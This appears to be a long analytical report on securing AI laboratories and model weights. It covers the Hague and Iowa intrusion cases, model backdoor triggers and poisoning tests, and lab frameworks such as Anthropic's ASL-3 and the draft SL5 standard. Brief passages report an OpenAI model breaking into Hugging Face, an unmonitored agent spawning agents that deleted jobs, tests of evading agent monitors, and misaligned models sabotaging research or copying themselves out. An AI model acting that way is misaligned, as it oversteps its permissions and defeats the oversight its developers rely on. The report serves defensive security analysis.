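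Investigators who find a strange trigger in a laboratory's model may not be able to tell whether a spy planted it. Reese and colleagues found that models sometimes develop triggers by accident. For example, a model that has seen cows mainly in fields may treat grass as a sign of a cow. IARPA's teams also could not be sure of removing a trigger completely without damaging the model, so a laboratory might have to go back to an older version and train it again.

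Filters for training data have not solved this either, and the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* treats reliable detection of malicious content as an open research problem. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise exercises in which intelligence staff attack laboratories' infrastructure while private specialists try to poison their models. A laboratory could start on a smaller scale by having one team train ten small models, plant a harmless trigger in some, and give all ten to a second team that doesn't know how many were altered. The second team's missed triggers and false alarms would give the laboratory some idea of how far to trust a clean result on its main model, although a large model would probably be harder to check.

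## Physical intrusion: Russian officers in The Hague and hired testers in Iowa

The attackers who tampered with LiteLLM and Axios could work from anywhere with an internet connection. Spies also carry out close-access operations, in which people or devices must be near the target.

In April 2018, the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers who had parked a car full of interception equipment beside an international organisation in The Hague. They left the country the same day. In September 2019, a sheriff in Iowa arrested two men who had entered a courthouse at night as part of a security test that the state's court system had hired them to do. They spent about 20 hours in jail, and prosecutors took more than four months to drop the charges.

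### The car in The Hague

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that countries obey the treaty banning such weapons. In spring 2018 it was investigating chemical attacks in Syria and the poisoning of a former Russian intelligence officer in Britain. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense*, delivered that October, gives a day-by-day account of the operation against it:

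- On 10 April, four men flew from Moscow to Amsterdam on diplomatic passports, two of which had numbers only one digit apart. An employee of the Russian embassy met them at the airport.
- On 11 April, they rented a small Citroën. Dutch military intelligence noticed them the same day during its regular counterintelligence work. Information from a foreign partner then helped it establish that they were preparing a close-access operation.
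- On 13 April, they left the car in a hotel car park next to the OPCW, with the boot facing the building. Equipment in the boot could break into Wi-Fi networks and collect users' passwords. A jacket covered the antenna.
- At 4:45 that afternoon, with the equipment running, Dutch officers stepped in.

The men had taken precautions. They carried many phones and a lot of cash, and they took the rubbish from their hotel room and threw it away elsewhere. But one of them had a receipt for a taxi from a street behind his unit's barracks to the Moscow airport.

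The U.S. Department of Justice charged the four men and three colleagues in October 2018. None of them appears to have stood trial, so the charges remain unproven. Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the allegations as "big fantasies", according to DutchNews' *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted* (2018). The Dutch government's official finding is that the men worked for Russian military intelligence, the GRU.

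According to the American indictment, the unit usually began by hacking from Russia. If that failed, or the hacked accounts had too little access, a team travelled to wherever the target's staff were, broke into a Wi-Fi network and passed the access to colleagues in Russia. Prosecutors describe three earlier trips in 2016, two to Rio de Janeiro and one to Lausanne, to target the agencies that had exposed Russian doping in sport.

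In Rio de Janeiro in August 2016, the group allegedly captured an Olympic anti-doping official's password and used it to reach athletes' medical records. A month later, two of the officers stayed in Lausanne during an anti-doping conference and allegedly used a hotel's Wi-Fi to get into a Canadian official's laptop. The official then found an unfamiliar message in the "sent" folder, ending "Sent from my SamsunCopenhagen". From the laptop, the group moved into the Canadian agency's network and stayed there until at least 24 October.

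The four men already had train tickets to Switzerland for 17 April 2018. One had been researching a Swiss laboratory that analyses samples for the OPCW.

A company would normally be pleased if its testers failed to break in over the internet, but this unit responded to such failures by sending officers in person. Both of the earlier successes involved officials who were travelling, and an ordinary test of their headquarters would not have covered the Wi-Fi they used on the road. AI researchers also travel to conferences. A laboratory can't authorise an attack on a hotel's network, but its testers can set up a hostile Wi-Fi network in its own office and see how staff laptops behave on it. The laboratory can also require a physical security key at every login, which makes a captured password much less useful.

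According to the Dutch account, counterintelligence found the team. The account does not mention any alarm at the OPCW. Testers in the same car park could have shown whether the OPCW's Wi-Fi was vulnerable, but not whether Dutch intelligence would notice a foreign team in time.

### A courthouse in Iowa

Iowa's Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, hired the Colorado security company Coalfire to test its computer systems and its buildings. The head of information technology at the court administration signed the $75,000 contract in May 2019, the Associated Press (2019) reported. The contract named three buildings, including the Dallas County Courthouse in the small town of Adel.

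According to KrebsOnSecurity (2020), Coalfire's staff were allowed to impersonate employees and follow people through doors, but not to force doors open or interfere with alarms. Security Current reports that they were also allowed to pick locks and install devices such as wireless routers. The courts did not want the local police to know about the test in advance.

The testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, had from 8 to 13 September to carry out the tests. They got into the Judicial Branch Building in Des Moines and left a business card, and a court employee congratulated them by email. Investigators later found a small electronic device with Coalfire's logo in another courthouse.

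The fullest account of the night in Adel is the testers' own court filing, *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). It gives only their side, but it relies heavily on police camera footage. The men found a courthouse door unlocked, closed it so that it locked, and reopened it, reportedly with a plastic cutting board. They then set off the alarm and waited.

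| Time on 11 September | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:31 am | The first police officer arrives |
| 12:41 am | The testers come downstairs with their hands raised and hand over a letter of authorisation |
| 12:54 am | After a sergeant has phoned a court official, a deputy tells them they can leave |
| 12:57 am | Sheriff Chad Leonard tells them the building belongs to the county, not the courts |
| 1:04 am | Deputies arrest them for burglary |

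KrebsOnSecurity relays a less favourable version of the phone calls, in which one contact did not answer and another doubted that the men had permission to break in. The letter named three officials, so both versions may be partly true.

The men faced up to seven years in prison, and a magistrate set bond at $50,000 each, ten times the original amount. She later said nobody had told her that the courts had hired them, and that she would have considered releasing them without bond if she had known.

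### Who could authorise the test

The sheriff had a point about the building, because the county controlled the courthouse, his office was responsible for its security, and several county departments unconnected to the courts worked there. The Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019) summarises a hearing at which officials explained what went wrong. Coalfire had drafted the contract, and no lawyer for the courts had reviewed it. The courts had told Coalfire during a 2015 test that they did not control the courthouses, but they may not have repeated this in 2019.

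The two sides also disagreed about the permitted hours. The testers say the rules allowed physical attacks "during the day and evening", which the document defined as 6 pm to 6 am. Court officials told the senators that any test outside 6 am to 6 pm needed their approval, and that they knew of no such request. An outside law firm concluded that the contract was ambiguous and that neither side had acted with ill intent, according to the Associated Press (2019). The firm also found it unclear whether the courts had authority over parts of a courthouse beyond the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers.

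Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass in October and dropped them on 30 January 2020. The testers sued the county and the sheriff. According to Iowa Capital Dispatch (2023), the county replied that a state official could not let anyone into a county-owned building. On 21 January 2026, the defendants agreed to pay $600,000. In *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, the testers' lawyer, Diaz (2026), calls the affair a "turf war" between the sheriff and the courts, which were immune from the lawsuit. The settlement left unresolved who could have authorised the entry.

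The arrests also led Iowa's Supreme Court, in October 2019, to prohibit testers from breaking into courthouses or entering them outside business hours. The court told its administrators to have a lawyer review each contract and to consult sheriffs. *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) objects that restrictions like these rule out the only kind of test that had revealed the weaknesses. De Mercurio and Wynn sell such tests, so they are not neutral, but it does seem odd to test a building's security only while it is open.

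The state senators who criticised the courts were worried that someone could have been hurt. Armed officers who answer an alarm at midnight cannot know that the intruders are harmless. Coalfire's chief executive said afterwards that the company would probably insist on informing the police before future tests of public buildings. Warning the police makes a test safer but less realistic, because they may respond differently. A possible compromise, based on the secret bank tests, is to tell one senior person who can stop the response if it becomes dangerous.

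### How the two operations compare

| | Russian team | Coalfire testers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A week planned in the Netherlands, then Switzerland; similar trips since 2016 | Six days for three buildings |
| Money | Total unknown; travel, equipment and a large amount of cash | $75,000, which also paid for tests of computer systems |
| Equipment | Hidden antenna and Wi-Fi interception gear that colleagues could control remotely | Improvised door tools and small electronic devices |
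| Legal risk | Expulsion, then American charges that matter mainly if they travel | Jail, $50,000 bond each and a possible seven years in prison |
| When someone notices | Abandon the equipment and leave | Stay, show the letter and wait for the police |

The equipment explains little of the difference. The Russians' backpack contained a "Wi-Fi Pineapple", a commercial product that many penetration testers own. The trip was probably not very expensive either, since one of the crime syndicates on RAND's scale could easily pay for four flights and a rented car.

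The Russian officers had more help than the Iowa testers and risked less. Their embassy supported them, and colleagues in Moscow could take over any access they gained. A diplomatic passport does not automatically give its holder immunity, but the Dutch chose to expel the men instead of arresting them. Getting caught may not have hurt their careers. In 2023, WIRED reported, citing unnamed Western intelligence sources, that one of the four had become head of another of Russia's best-known hacking units.

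A tester's duty to stay also limits what a test can measure. In Adel, the testers came downstairs ten minutes after the first officer arrived. A burglar might have escaped in that time. The test showed that the alarm worked and how fast the police came, but not whether they would have caught a burglar.

### Wi-Fi and planted devices

Wi-Fi signals pass through walls, and many organisations trust anyone on their Wi-Fi more than a stranger on the internet. In 2022, intruders exploited this at an organisation in Washington without going there. Volexity, the security company that investigated, reported that the intruders had stolen passwords but could not use them over the internet, where logins required a second proof of identity. The Wi-Fi required only a password, so they broke into a neighbouring organisation's computers over the internet and used a laptop there to connect to the target's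 Wi-Fi across the street.

Volexity blames APT28, a name for hacking activity that the Dutch government attributes to the same unit as the men in The Hague. No court or government appears to have confirmed APT28's involvement in the Washington case. A distant attacker who breaks into a laboratory's poorly secured neighbour can get most of the Wi-Fi access they would have from a car parked outside the laboratory. Testers can check for this without attacking the neighbour by renting a room next door and trying the laboratory's Wi-Fi from there.

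Someone who gets inside can also leave a device behind, such as a keystroke recorder or a small computer that connects outsiders to the internal network. The device keeps working after the visitor leaves, so even a five-minute visit is useful. The recorder at OpenAI needed no network. Coalfire left a device in the second Iowa courthouse, and a test could measure how many days pass before a building's owner finds one like it.

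### Leaking signals

A computer's side channels include the faint signals that all electronic equipment gives off. During the Second World War, engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories noticed that a cipher machine they had supplied to the American military was leaking the messages it encrypted. Army officers doubted that this mattered in practice. According to a declassified history by the National Security Agency, the engineers then sat in a building across the street from a room of these machines in New York, about 25 metres away, and recovered roughly three quarters of the secret text.

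AI chips also give off signals that can reveal information about the models they run. In 2024, researchers at North Carolina State University held a probe near a small Google chip and worked out the structure of the models running on it with almost perfect accuracy. They did not recover the weights. The chip was also meant for small devices, not for data centres, where thousands of chips work side by side and their signals mix. A spy near a laboratory would probably have more success stealing something small, such as a password or an encryption key.

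Measuring these signals is legally simple when a laboratory owns the machines and the room, but a company that rents both needs the owner's agreement.

### Natanz and networks without an internet connection

The most secure networks have no connection to the outside, so someone has to carry an attack in. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a program that damaged centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant before researchers discovered it in 2010. It changed the machines' speed while showing operators normal readings, and outside analysts estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. News reports citing unnamed officials attribute the operation to the United States and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged it.

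How the program got in is still disputed. The security company Symantec traced the infections it could study to five organisations in Iran, which suggests that a supplier's employee carried the code into the plant on a USB drive, perhaps without knowing. In 2019, Yahoo News reported, citing unnamed intelligence sources, that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence had helped deliver it. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant said in 2024 that the man was Dutch and may have brought the code in with a water pump, though some specialists doubted that a pump could carry it. More than one account may be true, because the attackers used several versions over a few years.

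Whether they used a careless supplier or a recruited engineer, the attackers relied on someone with a legitimate reason to enter. An AI laboratory that disconnects the machines holding its weights from the internet should therefore expect attackers to take more interest in the people who repair those machines. Penetration testers working over the internet would correctly report that they had found no way in, because the machines are not connected to it.

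### Physical access to AI data centres

Model weights are usually in data centres, often hundreds of kilometres from a laboratory's offices, and several companies may share responsibility for a single site. At the data centre in Abilene, Texas, OpenAI uses computers that Oracle provides in buildings that Crusoe developed. In other data centres, unrelated customers rent space in the same building. A tester who entered such a site with a letter from the laboratory alone would be in much the same position as the men in Adel. The laboratory needs written consent from the companies that own, operate and guard the building, and a contact at each who can be reached by phone at any hour.

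Technicians have good reasons to open the machines. While training a version of Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. It attributed roughly 78% of them, or about six a day, to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. At the same rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 37 such interruptions a day. Not every fault requires a visit, but guards at such a site would see people with tools and spare parts all the time, so one more would hardly attract attention.

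Even a few minutes of physical access to an open server can be a security risk. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix presented an attack called TEE.fail. For less than $1,000, they built a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory, and used it to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD processors. With these keys, they could fake the proof that an Nvidia AI chip was running in its protected mode. Customers rely on such protections to keep their data private even from the company that runs the data centre. Manufacturers generally do not promise that the protections will withstand this kind of physical attack, so a laboratory that rents its computers still needs to consider who has physical access to them.

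Construction workers can reach spaces that will later be sealed inside walls. In 1985, the United States stopped work on its new embassy in Moscow after discovering that Soviet builders had hidden listening devices in the structure. It eventually rebuilt the top floors with American workers, and the building opened in 2000. Thousands of people work on the largest AI data centres, many of them for subcontractors, and companies are in a hurry to finish. AI chips would be obsolete long before the end of a 15-year delay like the embassy's.

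A site abroad also depends on the host government, which controls the police, work permits and the electricity supply. OpenAI and its partners announced a large data centre in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon said that drones had directly hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged another in Bahrain. These were military attacks, not espionage, and no penetration test could have prevented them, but they show that a company cannot protect a foreign site by itself.

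The public evidence that spies have entered AI data centres is weak. The consultancy Gladstone AI reported in *America's Superintelligence Project* (April 2025) that attackers had stolen intellectual property from a leading American technology company's AI data centre. It also described an attempted attack on another site that could have shut that site down for months. Outsiders cannot check either claim, because Gladstone relied on unnamed sources and did not name the companies. The thieves may also have attacked the data centre over the internet without physically entering it.

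The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. A laboratory can test its own sites without waiting for them. With the builder's consent, it could hide ten harmless objects in server racks and unfinished walls and ask its inspectors to search. If they find six, they would probably miss at least four in ten real devices, and more if a professional had hidden them. After the site opens, the laboratory could ask a trusted technician to add an unapproved part during an ordinary repair, then count the days until someone asks about it.

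## Which attackers the laboratories say they can stop

A laboratory that can keep out a criminal gang may not be able to keep out Russian military intelligence, so it has to decide which attackers it will try to stop. The largest laboratories explain some of these decisions in their safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to prevent their models from causing severe harm. Frameworks usually cover the security of model weights, because a developer can't control a stolen copy. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, mostly by choice.

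Anthropic is the most explicit about which attackers it aims to stop. These include criminals and corporate spies, but not a state that specifically targets it or an employee who can get access to the systems that run its models. None of the five frameworks below contains an unconditional promise to stop a foreign intelligence service.

### Five frameworks compared

| Laboratory and version | Attackers it aims to stop | Attackers it excludes or does not mention |
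|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Hacktivists, criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees without access to systems that process the weights, and untargeted attacks by states | States that target the company, about ten non-state groups with similar means, employees with access to those systems, and insiders working for a state |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No list | No list |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Depends on the model: RAND's SL2 for most dangerous abilities, SL3 or SL4 for models that greatly speed up or automate AI research | Insiders and targeted state operations at SL2; state operations at SL3 |
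| Meta, February 2025 | Hackers and thieves in general | No distinction between kinds of attacker |
| xAI, August 2025 | Motivated attackers who do not work for a state | States, by implication; insiders not mentioned |

Laboratories revise these documents often, so newer versions may have replaced the ones from 2025.

Google DeepMind presents its security levels as recommendations for the whole industry, and whether it adopts them may depend on what other companies do. Meta promises to protect its most dangerous models only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practical.

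OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for models with a "High" capability, and also during development for models with a "Critical" capability. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic calls for OpenAI to discuss, as Anthropic does, which attackers it does and does not plan to withstand.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework in August 2026, after one of its models had broken into Hugging Face and another, Astra, had possibly reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) connects both events to its work on monitoring, alignment and containment. Containment is meant to keep a model from getting out. Some of its barriers would also hinder a thief, but an engineer with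 permission to copy the model could still steal it, even if the model cannot reach the internet.

Most of what follows concerns Anthropic because it has published the most. This is a little unfair, since laboratories that name no attackers give their critics much less to examine.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic calls its sets of protections AI Safety Levels. It first applied the third level, ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model needed ASL-3. ASL-3 has two parts, which deal with dangerous answers and theft of the model's weights.

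The security half requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It covers state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, such as sending the same malicious email to thousands of companies, but not those that target Anthropic specifically, for example by compromising an insider.

A footnote divides insiders into two groups. "Basic" insiders have no access to systems that process model weights, while "sophisticated" insiders have permanent access or can request it for a limited time. The labels depend on access rather than skill, so a skilled hacker in the sales department with no access to these systems counts as basic.

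The standard also excludes anyone whom a state has compromised. It covers a receptionist bribed by a criminal gang, but not one bribed by a foreign intelligence service for the same help. Because the security team will rarely know who is paying, the exclusion limits what Anthropic promises more than it changes how the defences work from day to day.

Anthropic's ASL-3 is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3, but it leaves out one of the two main types of attacker that SL3 is meant to stop, insiders with significant access. Anthropic would class them as sophisticated insiders, whom ASL-3 does not cover.

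The standard also covers only weights, so it would not apply to Linwei Ding's documents, which contained none, or to a recording of an executive meeting. Anthropic protects its other secrets under a broader security programme, but has published less about it.

### The change eight days before the launch

Until 14 May 2025, a footnote in Anthropic's policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic amended it that day to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) describes this as a minor revision.

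The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives a reason for each of the two dangers that ASL-3 was meant to address:

- For weapons, Anthropic worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through theft. The few employees who might be able to steal the model would add little to this risk.
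- For models that can do the work of a junior AI researcher, it worried mainly that the model itself would sabotage the company from inside. That danger generally doesn't depend on anyone stealing the weights.

Critics replied that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees the exclusion covered. They also pointed out that hackers often take over an employee's account. If Anthropic can't stop an engineer who has access, it may not be able to stop a criminal who has that engineer's password, although it promises to stop criminals. Someone might also steal a model for commercial reasons and then lose control of the copy, which could reach terrorists who could not have stolen it themselves.

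The first half of Anthropic's reasoning seems fairly convincing for the attackers the company had in mind. A small terrorist group would probably find it easier to look for a jailbreak than to recruit an engineer in San Francisco. The reasoning hardly applies to a foreign state that wants the model for its own industry or army, because Anthropic did not design ASL-3 for that danger.

The objection about stolen accounts is more troublesome, but Anthropic's access controls partly address it. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. A hacker with only a password would still lack the key and the approval.

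Because of the timing, critics also suspected that Anthropic had not met the old standard and had lowered it to avoid breaking its own policy. They may be right, but Anthropic may instead have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep. No public evidence shows which explanation is correct.

### Whether cloud companies' staff are insiders

Anthropic runs its models on computers owned by other companies, including Amazon and Google. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the internet forum LessWrong, argues that the models' weights cannot be safer than those companies' data centres. Anthropic promises to resist corporate espionage teams, but Habryka argues that such a team at a cloud company could physically reach the machines if it had an executive's support.

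Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections apply in every cloud environment and referred Habryka to the amendment of 14 May. Another Anthropic employee wrote that the attack was outside the policy's scope, and thought it natural to count anyone with authorised access as an insider, including people at partner companies. On this reading, the executives Habryka had in mind are sophisticated insiders, whom the standard does not cover.

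Habryka had understood the exclusion to cover perhaps 50 to 100 people, and thought the broader reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000. The employee had taken the footnote to mean authorised access to the weights themselves, and doubted that thousands of people at the partners had it. But the footnote refers to access to the systems that process the weights, which is a much larger category. "Even after asking around", the employee was not sure why Anthropic had worded it that way.

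The risk depends heavily on the size of the group. Suppose each person independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to steal the weights in a given year. The chance of at least one attempt is then about 0.7% with 75 people and about 22% with 2,500. The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, but a laboratory that doesn't know which group it has excluded cannot estimate the risk to within a factor of 30.

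Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely. He estimated a roughly 6% chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would think an attempt worth the risk within a year, and he thought Anthropic's security commitments had been unrealistically ambitious all along. He mainly complained that outsiders could not tell what Anthropic had promised. He seems to be right about that if people inside the company also read the footnote differently.

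### What later versions did with the promise

When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. It has since dropped the idea of promising a fixed level of security for each new level of danger.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

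The two differ most for models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any company with such a model make a strong argument that stealing it would not make even top-tier states significantly more able to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security close to RAND's SL4. The company should also be able to withstand malicious insiders with the highest level of access, "up to and including the company's CEO".

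Anthropic does not commit to meeting these recommendations alone. If it has a clear lead over its competitors, it promises to delay its work until it can argue that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with similarly capable models can make strong arguments of this kind, it promises to match their protections. It makes neither promise for the more likely case, in which the race is close and some companies are careless.

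On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had reached the threshold for accelerated AI research, based on what it expects from future models. The strictest recommendations in its policy therefore apply to Anthropic now.

Anthropic's own plans for this stage are less definite. It said in April that it had launched "moonshot" research projects on defending against the world's best-resourced attackers. It also plans to record all critical AI development work and have AI search the records for security threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees. This could have helped in a case like Ding's, where Google had the records but did not search them in time.

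As in 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 protections do not cover attacks by sophisticated insiders or by states using new methods, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's report. Anthropic wrote that no leading AI developer has protections that do. It also expects the problem to get harder, partly because stealing the weights becomes more attractive as the company makes its models harder to misuse or copy through the normal service.

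The rewrite probably describes more realistically what it would take to stop a state. But it is a weaker commitment, because Anthropic can now describe the necessary level of security, acknowledge that its own security falls short, and carry on.

### Measures against insiders and spies

In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding list of the measures it was planning for ASL-3. Several correspond closely to gaps that ordinary penetration tests leave:

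- outside testers who simulate insider threats and compromised software suppliers
- regular sweeps of its premises for listening devices
- physical red-teaming of its buildings
- fake model weights that raise an alarm when someone opens them
- several levels of clearance, with access to training techniques limited by role
- teaching employees about insider risk and encouraging them to report it

The ASL-3 report of May 2025 confirms that Anthropic uses decoys and runs red-team exercises. It mentions neither sweeps for listening devices nor tests with a simulated insider. Anthropic may have done both without disclosing them, to avoid alerting attackers.

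The report describes more than 100 new controls. Anthropic considers its limit on outgoing data the most unusual of them. With a hypothetical limit of 400 kilobytes a second, a thief would need about 29 days to remove a one-terabyte file from a secure area, or about a week after compressing it to a quarter of its size. Anthropic described its actual limit as preliminary.

Requiring a second person's approval should hinder even the insiders Anthropic does not promise to stop, but only if the second person thinks about each request. A laboratory could test this by having a trusted engineer make 20 requests over a few months, giving nonsensical reasons. If colleagues approve 19 of them, the requirement provides little protection.

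Anthropic began a larger effort in April 2026, when it decided that Claude Mythos Preview was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It blocked all outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems containing weights. Someone who loses permanent access but can still request it remains a sophisticated insider under the footnote. The change still helps because each request leaves a record and a colleague can refuse it.

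The monitoring of employees' work still has gaps. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how an employee, whose use of AI was not being logged, gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, also unmonitored, and Anthropic found out when one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent made a mistake but has no record to check this against. A dishonest employee who had found the same gap could have used an agent for something harder to notice.

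The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted some projects to approved staff, installed fingerprint readers at certain rooms and blocked unapproved outgoing internet connections. The newspaper linked these steps to worries about foreign spying. According to prosecutors, an employee without authorisation still got into an executive meeting room the following year, so the controls evidently did not cover every sensitive room.

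No laboratory appears to have published the results of any training against recruitment by spies. A laboratory could do so without much risk, for example by reporting how many of 100 employees told the security team about a staged recruitment attempt.

### Certificates, tests and reviews

Anthropic mentions several kinds of outside check, which answer different questions.

| Check | Question it answers | What Anthropic has made public |
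|---|---|---|
| Certification, such as ISO 27001 or SOC 2 Type 2 | Does the company have a sound process for managing security, and does it follow its own controls? | Which certificates and attestations it holds |
| Penetration test or red-team exercise | Can skilled attackers get in within the agreed limits? | That it commissions them, but no detailed results |
| Independent review of the design | Would these controls be enough against the chosen attackers? | That reviewers of an early ASL-3 design suggested important improvements |
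| Review of a risk report | Are the company's conclusions about danger reasonable? | Under its policy, the reviewer's written findings |

A security certificate can easily mislead someone who sees only the logo. For SOC 2 Type 2, an accountant checks over several months whether a company's controls worked as the company described them. The accountant does not have to imitate a state-backed insider, so a company that leaves such insiders out of its plans can still pass. Customers can often read the full report after signing a confidentiality agreement, but the public normally cannot.

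Laboratories have good reasons to keep penetration test results secret, at least until they have fixed the flaws. They could still publish as much as the Bank of England does about the banks it regulates, such as whether testers started with an employee's account and which general kinds of weakness they exploited.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a risk report covers a highly capable model and is significantly redacted. The reviewer sees almost everything and can publish criticism, which makes this the most open of the four checks. But the policy calls for expertise in dangerous AI capabilities, not in espionage, so a reviewer could be very good at judging whether a model might deceive its developers without knowing how a foreign intelligence service recruits an engineer.

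The public version of the August report shows why such access is necessary. It lists ten controls that protect the weights, but Anthropic removed the caveats about six of them and did not say which six. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the second person's approval is among the weak ones.

An employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The test was independent and at least some of its findings have been published, but it concerned misbehaving AI agents rather than human thieves.

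### What state laws require

Three American states have passed laws on the safety of the most advanced models. The main duties in these laws apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Law | In force | Security of weights | Independent audit | Test against insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers must publish their practices and follow them | Not required | Not required |
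| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Largely follows California | Not required | Apparently not required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to California | Every year from 2028 | Apparently not required |

California's law comes closest to mentioning insider threats explicitly. It requires a developer's published framework to describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties", but it sets no minimum level of protection. A developer that openly excludes sophisticated insiders, as Anthropic does, seems to comply as long as it describes its practices honestly and follows them. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep it vague.

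Californian developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it for research, this rule would apparently not require the developer to tell anyone, even if the developer noticed.

The Illinois audits could be more useful, depending on what the auditors examine. Auditors who only compare a developer's conduct with its framework will not question which attackers the framework leaves out. A good auditor could still check whether the second person who must approve requests for the weights ever refuses one.

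The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI goes a little further on insiders. Companies that sign its safety chapter must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders, but each company decides how capable an insider it has to withstand. Signatories also agree to check the backgrounds of people who could reach the weights and to test their defences regularly with red teams. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI signed the chapter in 2025, and Meta refused. OpenAI (2026) published a document in May explaining how its practices fit the code and California's law.

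## The draft SL5 standard: what defence against a leading state would require

None of the largest laboratories promises unconditionally to stop a foreign intelligence service that wants its models. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with laboratories and government specialists, has tried to describe what a laboratory would need to do to make that promise. The first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, dated March 2026, would require a laboratory to keep its best models on a network with no outside connection, inside shielded buildings where nobody may be alone with the machines.

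### Who wrote the draft and which attacker it assumes

Lisa Thiergart leads the task force with Philip Reiner, who runs the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They wrote the draft with four colleagues. Two months after the group began, Thiergart (2025) said in a talk, *Security*, that it had about 40 members. By the following March, about 100 people, including security engineers from leading laboratories, were working on the technical questions alone.

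The acknowledgements list OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency. The task force says these people do not necessarily endorse the contents, and no laboratory appears to have committed to the standard.

The draft SL5 standard assumes an attacker at RAND's OC5 level, with about 1,000 experts, years of work and up to $1 billion for one operation. The task force does not expect laboratories to withstand such an operation now. It wants them to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding they need it. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and a vetting system. It is a set of additions to an existing US government catalogue of security controls, and later versions will cover most of the ordinary controls.

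The task force mainly has in mind a laboratory close to automating its own research. Such a laboratory may gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, which makes it easier to cut the model off from the internet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that laboratories will probably automate research before they reach SL5. Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for accelerated research fits that prediction, though acceleration is not yet full automation.

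The draft also counts misaligned AI models as a kind of insider. Such models might sabotage research or copy themselves to outside computers, but the draft sets no measures specific to them.

### Staff levels, vetting and the two-person rule

Under the draft, a laboratory assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels (SenL-1 to SenL-5), based on how close the job comes to the protected models. Each level adds obligations to those of the level below.

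| Level | Vetting | Main obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A long disclosure form; a new check every 18 months at SenL-1 | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | The same form | Report foreign contacts, accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the employee and referees | Give notice of travel, obtain a second person's approval for critical actions |
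| SenL-5, for custodians of the weights | Interviews as at SenL-4; a new check every 13 months | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

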